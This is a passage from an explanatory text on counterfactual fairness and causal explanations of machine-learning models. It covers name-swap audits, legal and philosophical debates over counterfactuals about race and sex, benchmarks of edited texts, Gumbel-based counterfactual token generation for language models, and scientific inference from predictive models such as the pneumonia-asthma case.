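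Names also carry other information. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that Hispanic names do not isolate race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names from eight groups and treats its labels as describing the names, not anyone's actual race or sex. Kusner and colleagues interpret a name swap as an intervention on how others perceive a person's race.

If the model's decision changes when only the name on the application is swapped, the decision depends on the name. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment, especially if the decisions change in the same direction across many names. If the decision doesn't change, the model may still be unfair in the way the red-car predictor is. Suppose earlier employers discriminated against Black applicants and left them with gaps in their work history. A model that penalises such gaps would pass every name-swap test, because both CVs in each pair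 contain the same gap.

### The legal ideas behind the tests

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, using an apparently neutral rule that disadvantages a group. The attribute flip and the name swap resemble a test for disparate treatment. Demographic parity is closer to disparate impact and to its British counterpart, indirect discrimination. Neither kind of test is enough to decide a legal case. An employer may be able to defend unequal rates as a business necessity, for example if the job requires experience that one group more often has.

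Path-specific fairness is structured like that defence, since both allow some effects of group membership and forbid others. Counterfactual fairness has no close legal equivalent. Like disparate impact, it covers harm done through neutral features, but it applies to individuals and requires group membership to be a cause. Black and colleagues point out that the law on disparate impact and indirect discrimination doesn't require this causal link, so a test for counterfactual fairness could miss discrimination that a court would recognise.

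The criterion could also conflict with the ban on disparate treatment. An insurer that used X − A would charge two owners of the same car different prices because of their race, and it would be hard to persuade a court that this was fair. Some lenders couldn't use such a predictor anyway. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lending platform, notes that the law prohibits lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics. The auditors had to estimate race and sex from applicants' names, so they could compare groups but had no recorded attribute to flip.

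## Whether "had this person been of another race or sex" has a definite answer

In the red-car example, we worked out which car a driver would have had in the other group by subtracting 1 from its redness. This assumes that there is a fact about what the same driver would have been like in that group. Many philosophers and social scientists doubt that there is one. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

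1. A counterfactual about a person has a definite answer only if we can say what changes and keep the rest of the person the same.
2. Race and sex consist partly of social relations, such as where people live, what they study and how others treat them, and these are among the things we would have to keep the same.
3. "Had this person been of another race or sex" therefore doesn't describe a definite change.

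American courts often assume that there is a definite answer to what would have happened had a person been of another race or sex. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Pearl supports his account of discrimination by citing a ruling in which the court asked what an employer would have done if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Supreme Court case that shows how the answer can depend on what stays the same when we imagine a person of another sex. An employer fired a man for being gay. The majority held that this was sex discrimination, because a woman attracted to men would have kept her job. The dissenters replied that a woman attracted to women would also have been fired.

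Changing a single attribute can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose one hiring model receives each applicant's sex and their partner's sex, and rejects anyone for whom the two match. Another receives the applicant's sex and sexual orientation, and rejects anyone listed as gay. If everyone listed as gay has a partner of the same sex and nobody else does, the two models make identical decisions. But if we change only the entry for sex in a gay man's file, the first model accepts him and the second still rejects him. The question has a definite answer for each model, but the answer depends on which facts about the applicant someone chose to record.

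### Four versions of the objection

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause. He defined the effect of a treatment as the difference between what would happen to the same unit with it and without it. A patient can take a drug or not, but Holland thought that a person whose attributes changed would no longer be the same unit. He and Donald Rubin summed up the requirement as "no causation without manipulation". Holland's argument doesn't depend on what race is, so it would apply equally to eye colour.

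Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers manipulation the wrong issue. The signs of race are easy to change. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. But race affects people's lives from prenatal care onwards, so we can't suppose that a 23-year-old has a different race and the same past. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have used the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in 2017, since many earlier events would also have had to be different. In this version of the argument, nobody can meet the requirement of a definite change because of the social character of race.

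Backtracking counterfactuals allow the past to vary, but the model might approve the applicant in some possible pasts and refuse them in others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, focus on modularity, the requirement that an intervention on one variable leave the other equations unchanged. Their example is a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Mass on Sundays. They argue that the diagram is wrong because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. If the diagram were right, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and Catholicism would otherwise keep its meaning and effects.

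Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex and the choice of course in the Berkeley admissions example. In our society, part of what it means to be a man or a woman is that people expect men to study mathematics. A calculation that changes an applicant's sex but holds the course fixed treats this expectation as separate from sex. They also argue that if sex were only a bodily trait, like having attached earlobes, rejecting people for it might be irrational or unkind but would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is.

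Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument relies most on the second premise, which is stronger for whole societies than for individuals. They accept that one Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic. Similarly, people would still associate mathematics with men if one applicant had been a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that individual cases matter in these diagrams only as evidence of general relationships. That answer is fair for a study of an admissions system, but a refused applicant is asking about one case.

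Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, set out three views of race: that it is biological, that it doesn't exist, and that societies create it. They argue that counterfactual fairness fits only the biological view, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They also doubt that we can say which imagined world is most similar to ours. To judge whether a woman called Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina, we must decide which similarities matter, and people with different experiences may decide differently.

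Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore rely on both premises, but they describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about the person except race the same. That describes an attribute flip, whereas the definition by Kusner and colleagues also lets the effects of race change. Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how we know which features don't depend on race. That question does apply to the definition by Kusner and colleagues, because we need the answer to decide which features to keep the same.

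### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Pearl rejects Holland's slogan. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report, he holds that a variable can be a cause even if nobody can change it. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of smoking. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but we know what such an experiment would involve and can ask what it would show. The economist James Heckman similarly separates defining an effect from being able to measure it.

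This is a good answer to the objection that we can't change a person's race in practice, and Kohler-Hausmann accepts it. But it doesn't address the claim that social relations partly make up race. We can write do(race = white), but the notation doesn't specify whether a person's school is part of race, an effect of it or something separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare the problem to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule. We can describe the operation exactly, but it leaves a hydroxide ion, and we can't infer from the ion how water would behave.

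Weinberger offers a more useful test than whether anyone could change a person's race. The test is whether we can imagine race varying while at least some other things about the person stay the same. If nothing could stay the same, we couldn't distinguish race causing a refusal from race merely being evidence that someone would be refused.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, ask what a decision-maker would have done after perceiving the applicant's race differently. The treatment happens to the decision-maker, so the applicant doesn't have to change. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, places the treatment at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's education, income and anything else settled before then can stay the same, but anything that comes afterwards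 may be an effect of the perception.

Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit over traffic stops in a North Carolina county in which the timing mattered. An expert analysed 20,059 stop forms to estimate whether being Latino affected what happened after the stop. The judge objected that the analysis left out facts such as how drivers behaved towards the police. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for such facts could hide discrimination, because an officer who has already noticed a driver's ethnicity may treat the driver differently or record the same behaviour as more hostile.

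For a trained model, the equivalent of perception is receiving the file. Changing the perceived race then means changing an entry or a name, and the question becomes a counterfactual about the model. This is easier to answer than the same question about an employer, because an employer who rereads a CV has already seen it.

The drawback is that we no longer ask how the applicant came to have that file. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". The approach therefore misses the effects of earlier discrimination, such as gaps in an applicant's work history. It can also miss redlining, in which lenders treat areas with many minority residents differently without recording anyone's race.

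#### Whether perceived race can be separated from the rest of the file

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend their objection to cover perceptions. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to regard a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone in high-status clothes as white. Perceiving race therefore changes how people understand other things they see, and those things affect which race they perceive.

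Giving two people identical records may then make them less alike in other ways. Suppose a prosecutor reads that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location surprising only for the white suspect. A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may also draw different conclusions about the two suspects from the same number of past arrests.

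Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study that found similar charging rates for Black and white suspects with similar files. The researchers concluded that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that we can't tell whether equal rates are fair until we decide how prosecutors should interpret those files. If police arrest Black people more readily, a fair prosecutor might give their past arrests less weight, and treating identical records the same would then be unfair.

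For a trained model, this objection affects how we interpret the test more than it affects the result. If changing the entry for race also changes how much past arrests count, the new output reflects both effects, and we don't have to separate the two effects to learn whether the output would differ. But if the output stays the same, we still have to ask whether the two people should have received the same output.

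#### Race and its signals

Weinberger objects that perception can't simply replace race. In a hiring diagram, race affects the decision through the employer's reaction, but also through earlier discrimination that denied the applicant a chance to gain qualifications. What this employer perceives can't explain those qualifications. Weinberger therefore keeps race in the diagram and adds a signal of it, such as a name:

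$$\text{category} \;\rightarrow\; \text{signal} \;\rightarrow\; \text{decision}$$

To test for discrimination, we keep the applicant's race the same and give the signal the value it would have had if the applicant's race had been different. Weinberger compares this to testing whether a painting's authenticity affects its price. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but we could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity matters because of how our society values art, but it is not the same as the painting's label in the catalogue. Weinberger argues that race can likewise be a social category without being identical to its signals.

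On one view that Weinberger considers, an employer who rejects a white applicant after mistaking them for Black has not racially discriminated against them, because the signal of the applicant's race was wrong. Other scholars, whom Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, think discrimination is wrong because the discriminator acts on the social meaning of race, whatever the victim's actual race.

Weinberger also recognises that the method sometimes breaks down. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics had a man perform Hillary Clinton's part and a woman perform Donald Trump's, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction may not show that Clinton had not suffered from being a woman, because people judge smiles differently in men and women, and perhaps the actor should have smiled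 less. Once we start adjusting gestures, tone and clothing, it is hard to say where to stop, and the question of how Clinton would have fared as a man no longer has a definite answer.

### An identical CV with another name

Suppose an employer rejects a CV with the name Jamal and would have accepted the same CV with the name Greg. All of these positions are consistent with saying that the name made the difference, but they differ on whether this is an effect of race.

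Weinberger thinks changing the name on a CV is a clear test of racial discrimination, because the name is the employer's only clue to the applicant's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan, who ran the well-known experiment with CVs, left out the names Maurice and Jerome because people they surveyed didn't perceive them as Black names, although Black parents chose them disproportionately often. The test would be less clear if the CV also named a college or neighbourhood that suggested the applicant's race.

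Kohler-Hausmann values such experiments but denies that they isolate race. An employer may think less of a high-school diploma from a Black applicant because segregation left many Black schools worse off. A researcher could specify a mostly white school, an integrated school or a test score, but each has its own associations. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the experiment reveals discrimination because we already believe that people with these credentials deserve the same response. One can hold this view and still accept the result, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions people draw from much of this research.

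Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the causal test and the social view of race. They describe a bird trained to peck at anything red. We can say that it pecked because an object was red or because it was crimson, but we shouldn't put both colours in one diagram as separate causes, since nobody can change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. We can instead use two diagrams, one with broad colours and one with exact shades, and a rule that matches each shade to its broad colour. Modularity has to hold only within each diagram. They treat race in the same way, as a summary of more specific features that may include a person's appearance, ancestry, name and education.

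A name swap then measures the effect of race if

$$\begin{aligned} &P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{race}_1)) - P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{race}_2)) \\ &\quad = P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{CV}_1)) - P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{CV}_2)) \end{aligned}$$

where the two CVs differ only in the name. The equation holds if every way of changing the specific features that changes race has the same effect on callbacks, just as the bird stops pecking whether crimson becomes cyan or turquoise. That is a demanding condition. Changing the university on a CV from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may not have the same effect as changing Greg to Jamal. If the effects differ, we have to decide how much each should count, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this is partly a moral decision.

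This solves the logical problem that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised, but it doesn't guarantee a definite answer. According to Mossé and colleagues, the philosopher Tolbert doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough for racial categories to explain much. There may also be few or no real people who match one of the CVs. An auditor could still reasonably compare Black and white graduates of a mostly white school, even if the Black graduates are unusual, on the grounds that both groups deserve the same opportunities.

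### An applicant whose school and postcode would have differed

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's school and postcode but not their name or race. A Black applicant scores 50 and needs 60. A school in a richer district would have added 8 points, and a postcode there 6.

| What would have been different had the applicant been white | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name | 50 | Refused |
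| Name and postcode | 56 | Refused |
| Name and school | 58 | Refused |
| Name, school and postcode | 64 | Approved |

Greiner and Rubin's approach uses only the top row, since the school and postcode were settled before the lender saw the file. It finds no discrimination by this lender. Weinberger's method gives the same result if we assume a lender may fairly use these two features, but he treats that as a moral assumption, which the applicant could reject.

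The remaining rows raise the question of whether the school and postcode are effects of race or part of it. Kusner and colleagues would treat them as effects, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would treat them as at least partly constitutive of race. The answer makes little difference to the bottom row, because if a change of race would have brought a different school and postcode, the changed file is the same either way. The dispute matters most in the other rows, where race changes but the school or the postcode stays fixed. Path-specific fairness relies on such combinations, so it is more exposed to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection than the original form of counterfactual fairness is.

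The original form still has to keep something about the applicant the same, such as the "knowledge" that Kusner and colleagues inferred for law students. If growing up in another racial group would have changed this too, it isn't clear what makes the imagined applicant the same person. Weinberger discusses a thought experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes to change the child's race. The child's life might then be so different that they never apply for the job. Similarly, they might never apply for a loan, and the model would have no application to score.

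Often we can ask a narrower question, such as whether the model would have approved the loan if this applicant had gone to the other school and lived in the other postcode. This is still a counterfactual about the world, since a better school might also have raised the applicant's income. But answering it doesn't require us to say what the applicant would have been like as a white person. Kohler-Hausmann criticises a similar proposal for whole populations, because being Black or white might not affect health in the same way if both groups had the same incomes and neighbourhoods. That worry is much weaker when we change one person's school and leave the rest of society unchanged.

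The narrower question doesn't mention race, so its answer alone can't show that the refusal was racial discrimination. We would also need evidence that segregation kept the applicant out of the better school and postcode, and a reason to hold the lender responsible for relying on the effects of that segregation.

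## Features that are not inputs: text, images and language models

The lender in the last example could test a different school by changing the applicant's school entry. Many models now take text or images as input instead. A language model, for instance, receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An applicant's experience may be spread over a whole personal statement, and a patient's age may show in thousands of pixels of a scan. We can still change any token or pixel and run the model again, but changing the experience or the age requires a new text or image.

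The difficulty is deciding what else should change in the new version. That decision requires assumptions about the world, even if the question is only about the model.

### Three ways to edit a personal statement

Suppose a hiring model reads this statement: "I am 40. I left university at 22 with a bachelor's degree, and I have eight years' experience of designing bridges." The applicant asks what the model would have predicted if they had a doctorate. We could edit the second sentence in three ways:

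| Edit | New second sentence |
|---|---|
| Swap one token | I left university at 22 with a doctoral degree, and I have eight years' experience of designing bridges. |
| Rewrite, keeping everything else | I left university at 27 with a doctoral degree, and I have eight years' experience of designing bridges. |
| Regenerate from a causal model | I left university at 27 with a doctoral degree, and I have twelve years' experience of designing bridges. |

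Swapping a token is the method most like retyping an entry, and it requires no knowledge of careers. But hardly anyone finishes a doctorate at 22, so the model may respond to the unusual combination of age and degree as well as to the degree itself.

The rewrite removes the oddity, but the editor had to treat the age at leaving university as part of having a doctorate and the years of work as separate. Another editor might think that the extra five years of study would shorten the applicant's working life, and change the eight years of work to three. An instruction to keep everything else the same doesn't settle which edit is right.

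To regenerate the text, we need equations. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use this one for experience:

$$\text{experience} = 0.5 \times \text{age} + 0.3 \times \text{education} + U$$

Toker and colleagues round the result of their equation for experience to 0, 1 or 2, where 1 means 6 to 10 years and 2 means 11 to 25. Age is coded as 1 for people between 33 and 44. Education is coded as 1 for a bachelor's degree and 3 for a doctorate. If our applicant's background factor U is 0.3, the equation gives 1.1 with the bachelor's degree and 1.7 with the doctorate, so their experience rises from level 1 to level 2. If U is 0, the doctorate gives 1.4, which rounds to 1, so their experience can stay at eight years. We can't tell from the statement whether the experience changes, because eight years fits any U from −0.3 to 0.7. Given how Toker and colleagues distribute U, the chance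 that it changes is slightly over one half.

The equation is open to dispute, since a doctorate could just as well reduce the time spent working. Toker and colleagues don't intend their equations to match the real labour market. With a different equation, the new statement might have three years instead of twelve, and the hiring model's score might fall instead of rise.

An auditor who suspects that the model rewards the word "doctoral" should swap that token and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Someone deciding whether to take a doctorate needs the text regenerated to reflect the degree, using equations that describe real careers.

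### Benchmarks of edited texts

A text can express features, such as experience, that are not separate inputs to the model. Researchers call these features concepts. Several methods estimate how much a concept affects a model's predictions. To check the estimates, researchers need to run the model on pairs of texts that differ in the concept.

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write such pairs. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked for versions that changed one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept everything else the same. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and gets four stars out of five. When the review is edited to call the lobster terrible, the rating falls to two. The full set has 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one. Most of the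 explanation methods tested did no better than a simple baseline, which took the model's prediction for another review with the desired combination of aspects.

These edits resemble the rewrite in the table. They leave out any effect of one aspect on another, such as a bad lobster making a diner less patient with the waiter. They also rely on people's guesses about what the reviewer would have written.

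Toker and colleagues replaced the guesses with a causal model they wrote themselves. Its equations produce a list of concepts. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns the list into a text using a template and some invented personal details, which serve as background factors. To make a counterfactual text, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recalculate the others and run GPT-4o again with the same template and details. They set GPT-4o to output the most probable token each time, so that chance doesn't affect the text.

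They built three datasets this way: interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Together these contain 3,247 pairs of texts, averaging over 300 words each. Human judges rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds, and the pairs scored 4.44 out of 5.

Even so, regeneration can change details that aren't in the equations. In one pair, a male psychiatric nurse becomes a female intensive care nurse, because gender affects department in the equations. Both have the same type of nursing licence, but the man first trained for a higher one, while the woman trained for her current licence from the start. GPT-4o made up this difference, and it may affect the output of a model that reads the two interviews.

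Toker and colleagues used the pairs to test eight explanation methods on five models. The best method searches a collection for similar texts that already have the desired concept, judging similarity with a network trained on the same prediction task. Its average error was 0.34, where zero is perfect. When comparing two changes, it correctly identified which had the larger effect on a given prediction 74 per cent of the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the text gave an average error of 0.55 and identified the larger effect 49 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

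On the restaurant reviews, rewriting by a language model had beaten this kind of search. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit much as people do, which helps when people wrote the texts used as the standard but not when equations generated them. In the second case, the search also had an advantage because it drew on texts from the same equations.

Telling the language model about the causal structure did not clearly help. Toker and colleagues write that the best instructions named the concepts that could change as a result and those that had to stay fixed, but their figures show a slightly lower error when every other concept was kept fixed (0.54 against 0.57). The instructions specified which concepts might change but not by how much, and the model's guesses may have added more error than they removed.

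They also report that GPT-4o, when used to make the predictions, responded less to race, gender and age than the equations imply, and they attribute this to its safety training. The evidence is mixed. In the personal statements, changing the race shifted GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by a total of 0.42, compared with 0.64 in the equations. In the interviews with nurses, the shift was 0.72, the largest of any model and well above the 0.48 in the equations. In these equations, race affects an applicant's quality only through education, so a statement with a different race may also mention a different degree. The size of the shift therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-4o responds to race itself.

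### Images

Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, asks whether a model that labels a picture "cow" has responded to the animal's shape or to the grassland behind it. No single pixel represents grassland, so one of Shukla's methods divides the picture into regions, finds those that most resemble example pictures of grassland and those that mattered most to the label, and measures how much the two sets overlap. This method doesn't require generating a new picture, but it wouldn't work for a trait such as age, which has no region of its own.

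To change someone's age in a photograph, we would probably use an image generator. A generator trained on photographs may add grey hair and glasses along with the wrinkles, because they often occur together. We then have to decide whether grey hair is part of looking older and whether the glasses should stay off, just as the editor had to decide about the years of experience. We can't answer these questions by checking whether the image looks realistic. *Counterfactual World Models* makes the same point about programs that generate the outcomes of physical events.

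### Keeping the random draws fixed

So far we have assumed that a model always returns the same output for the same text, but chatbots usually don't. At each step, the language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a procedure called a sampler draws one at random.

Suppose a chatbot decides whether to interview the bridge designer. The probability that it answers "yes" is 60 per cent for the original statement and 70 per cent for the version with a doctorate. The applicant got a "no" and asks whether a doctorate would have changed the answer.

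If the chatbot answers "yes" to the new statement, we have learned little, because it might also have answered "yes" to the old statement on a second try. Two runs on the same statement give different answers 48 per cent of the time. The same problem affects name-swap audits of chatbots that sample their answers.

We can instead treat the random draws as background factors and keep them fixed, as in Pearl's three steps. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with new draws, the chatbot may thank the user for asking. If we reuse the original draws, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender.

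Their method uses random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many values. It works as follows:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each word's probability.
2. Draw a Gumbel number *g* for each word, for example by calculating −ln(−ln *u*) for a random *u* between 0 and 1.
3. Add the two, and output the word with the highest total.
4. Change the text, calculate the new probabilities, add the same Gumbel numbers as before, and again output the word with the highest total.

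In symbols, the sampler returns

$$\arg\max_{t} \; (\ln p_t + g_t)$$

where *p*ₜ is the probability of word *t*. With Gumbel numbers, each word wins with exactly its own probability. Suppose the draws were 0.20 for "yes" and 0.90 for "no":

| Word | Total for the original statement | Total with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| yes | ln 0.6 + 0.20 = −0.31 | ln 0.7 + 0.20 = −0.16 |
| no | ln 0.4 + 0.90 = −0.02 | ln 0.3 + 0.90 = −0.30 |

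On these draws, adding the doctorate would have changed the answer from "no" to "yes". Other draws that give "no" for the original statement would still give "no" with the doctorate. Across all draws that give "no" for the original statement, the probability of a "yes" with the doctorate is (0.7 − 0.6)/0.4, or 25 per cent. An applicant who had already got a "yes" would certainly have kept it.

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step to reproduce the draws later. If nobody stored it, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to sample draws that would have led to the observed text. They draw a total for the observed word, draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract the log probabilities to recover the draws. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered draws to produce altered versions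 of students' writing.

Fixed draws make comparisons more efficient. Our two statements get different answers 46 per cent of the time with separate draws, but 10 per cent with shared Gumbel numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares language models on the same draws and reaches the same conclusions on standard tests with up to 75 per cent fewer samples than separate draws require.

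In longer texts, each draw is tied to a position in the text. If the changed text gains a word, every later draw applies to a different part of the sentence, so keeping the draws fixed becomes less meaningful as the texts diverge. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the captain in a story from Lyra to Maeve, the next sentence stayed the same, but the ending changed from sad to happy.

They also had Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the records using the same random draws. The change left income the same or lowered it for most men, and left it the same or raised it for most women. The original records had the same median income for both sexes, so comparing the medians would have missed this. The effects varied more when the model could also rewrite the details it had placed between sex and income, such as occupation. The order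 in which the model wrote the details determined which effects were possible, regardless of what happens in real careers. It wrote education after income, so changing someone's education could not affect their income.

### Other noise, other answers

The 25 per cent depends on the sampler using Gumbel numbers. Another sampler could draw one number *u* between 0 and 1, and answer "yes" to the original statement if *u* is below 0.6 and to the version with a doctorate if *u* is above 0.3. The probabilities would still be 60 and 70 per cent, but everyone who got a "no" would have got a "yes" with a doctorate.

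| Draws for the new statement | Chance of "yes" after a "yes" | Chance of "yes" after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel numbers | 100% | 25% |
| New draws | 70% | 70% |
| Same *u*, reversed rule | 50% | 100% |

We could not determine which row is right from any number of ordinary runs, for the same reason that no trial could settle the training course example. The range can be wider with other probabilities. Beckers gives a two-answer example in which one choice of noise makes a change of answer certain and another makes it impossible.

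When there are more than two words, ordinary samplers can also produce such disagreements. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) consider a common method that gives each option a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and picks the option whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose options A, B, C and D have probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 per cent, and the sampler picks B. The probabilities then change to 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent. With the same random number, the sampler now picks C if the program lists the options in the order A, B, C, D, but D if the order is A, B, D, C.

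Picking C seems wrong, because C has become less likely while B's probability has stayed the same. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a rule called counterfactual stability, under which the answer may switch to another option only if that option's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original option's. Gumbel numbers always satisfy this rule, which is the main argument for using them. But the rule can't be tested with data, and the sampler in a real chatbot may not follow it.

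In principle, we could examine that sampler. A computer's random numbers normally come from a deterministic program, so they can be recorded, unlike a person's background factors. Beckers notes that this would require software details that chatbots don't keep. The Gumbel method avoids the problem by replacing the sampler, so it doesn't describe what the original sampler would have done.

Beckers prefers to treat the draws as truly random. On that view, the old draw contains no information about a different prompt, and we find out what the chatbot might have answered by running it again. This works with any chatbot, including those whose code is secret. Beckers adds that stability is a disadvantage when searching for counterfactual explanations, because it favours answers close to the original, and the aim is to find a change to the prompt that alters the answer.

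The most useful reply to the bridge designer is probably that the chance of an interview was 60 per cent and would have been 70 per cent with "doctoral" in the statement. Anyone who can run the chatbot repeatedly can estimate both figures, and neither depends on the choice of noise. The second figure still depends on whether the new statement mentions three, eight or twelve years of experience.

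## Scientific conclusions drawn from explanations of predictive models

Scientists also ask for explanations of models, usually to learn about what the model predicts, such as a disease or a harvest. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a case from the mid-1990s that shows the danger of this. A project was training models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

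The rule was true of the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital treatment, however, asthmatics are at much higher risk. Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die in intensive care, 20 per cent would die at home, and 11 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on the records would predict a 5 per cent risk of death for asthmatics, and a hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would quadruple their risk.

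The project's neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect them to see what they had learned. On one set of records, the networks scored 0.86 at ranking patients by risk, and logistic regression scored 0.77. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they didn't know what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

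Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called this a good model for health insurers but said it needed repair before being used to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict outcomes under the usual care, but a doctor needs to know what would happen if the care were different.

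### From a question about the world to an answer from the model

The asthma rule was easy to read, but recognizing what was wrong with it required knowing how hospitals admitted patients. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that the main obstacle to learning from a model is less its complexity than a lack of evidence about how it relates to the world. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) report her view that we can learn about the world from complex models as long as we can assess this "link uncertainty". They then try to define that link.

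Auditors and scientists study models for different reasons. An auditor checks the model against a standard and may care how it behaves on inputs that never occur. A scientist wants to learn from the model, and so needs properties of it that correspond to something in the world.

In a simple model, a single weight can be such a property. Their invented researcher, Laura, studies how students' grades in mathematics and Portuguese go together, using real data from schools in Portugal. Grades run from 0 to 20. A straight-line fit predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and 0.77 more for each extra point in Portuguese, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the available features cuts the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about students. Laura can still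 learn from the network as a whole, in five steps:

1. She writes her question as a formula. She wants E[*Y* | *X*ₚ], the expected maths grade *Y* of students with a given Portuguese grade *X*ₚ.
2. She checks that a perfect predictor would answer it. If training penalises squared errors, the best possible predictor *m* returns the expected maths grade for each full set of features. Averaging *m* over the students who share a Portuguese grade gives what she wants.
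3. She defines the same calculation for any model, in such a way that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
4. She estimates the answer by averaging the network's predictions at each Portuguese grade. Because some grades are rare, she adds copies of the students with their Portuguese grades moved up or down by as much as three points, on the grounds that grading is about that noisy.
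5. She estimates the error, which comes partly from the network's imperfections and partly from having limited data to average over.

The second step relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, m(X) \mid X_p \,\big]$$

Suppose that, given their other features, 60 per cent of students with a Portuguese grade of 14 have an expected maths grade of 13 and the other 40 per cent have an expected grade of 11. The expected maths grade for students with a Portuguese grade of 14 is then 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 11 = 12.2.

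Laura's error bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide elsewhere. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, and the bands that include this uncertainty assume that the training procedure finds the right answer on average, which nobody can test.

Laura could have averaged the students' actual maths grades without using the network. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves advise against using a model when another method is more reliable. They think a model helps most when the features are easy to record but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, because the model can predict the missing outcomes.

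The second step also rules out many questions scientists care about. Laura might ask whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve students' maths, or whether a particular student would have done better with tutoring at a young age. These questions belong to the upper two rungs of Pearl's ladder, and even a perfect predictor can only be used to answer questions on the lowest. A perfect predictor trained on the pneumonia records would still have given asthmatics a low risk.

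### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

With the right causal knowledge, one common kind of explanation can answer some of these questions. A partial dependence plot shows a model's average prediction as one input varies. To find its height at *x*, we put *x* in everybody's file, leave their other entries alone, run the model and average the results:

$$\text{PD}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, c_i)$$

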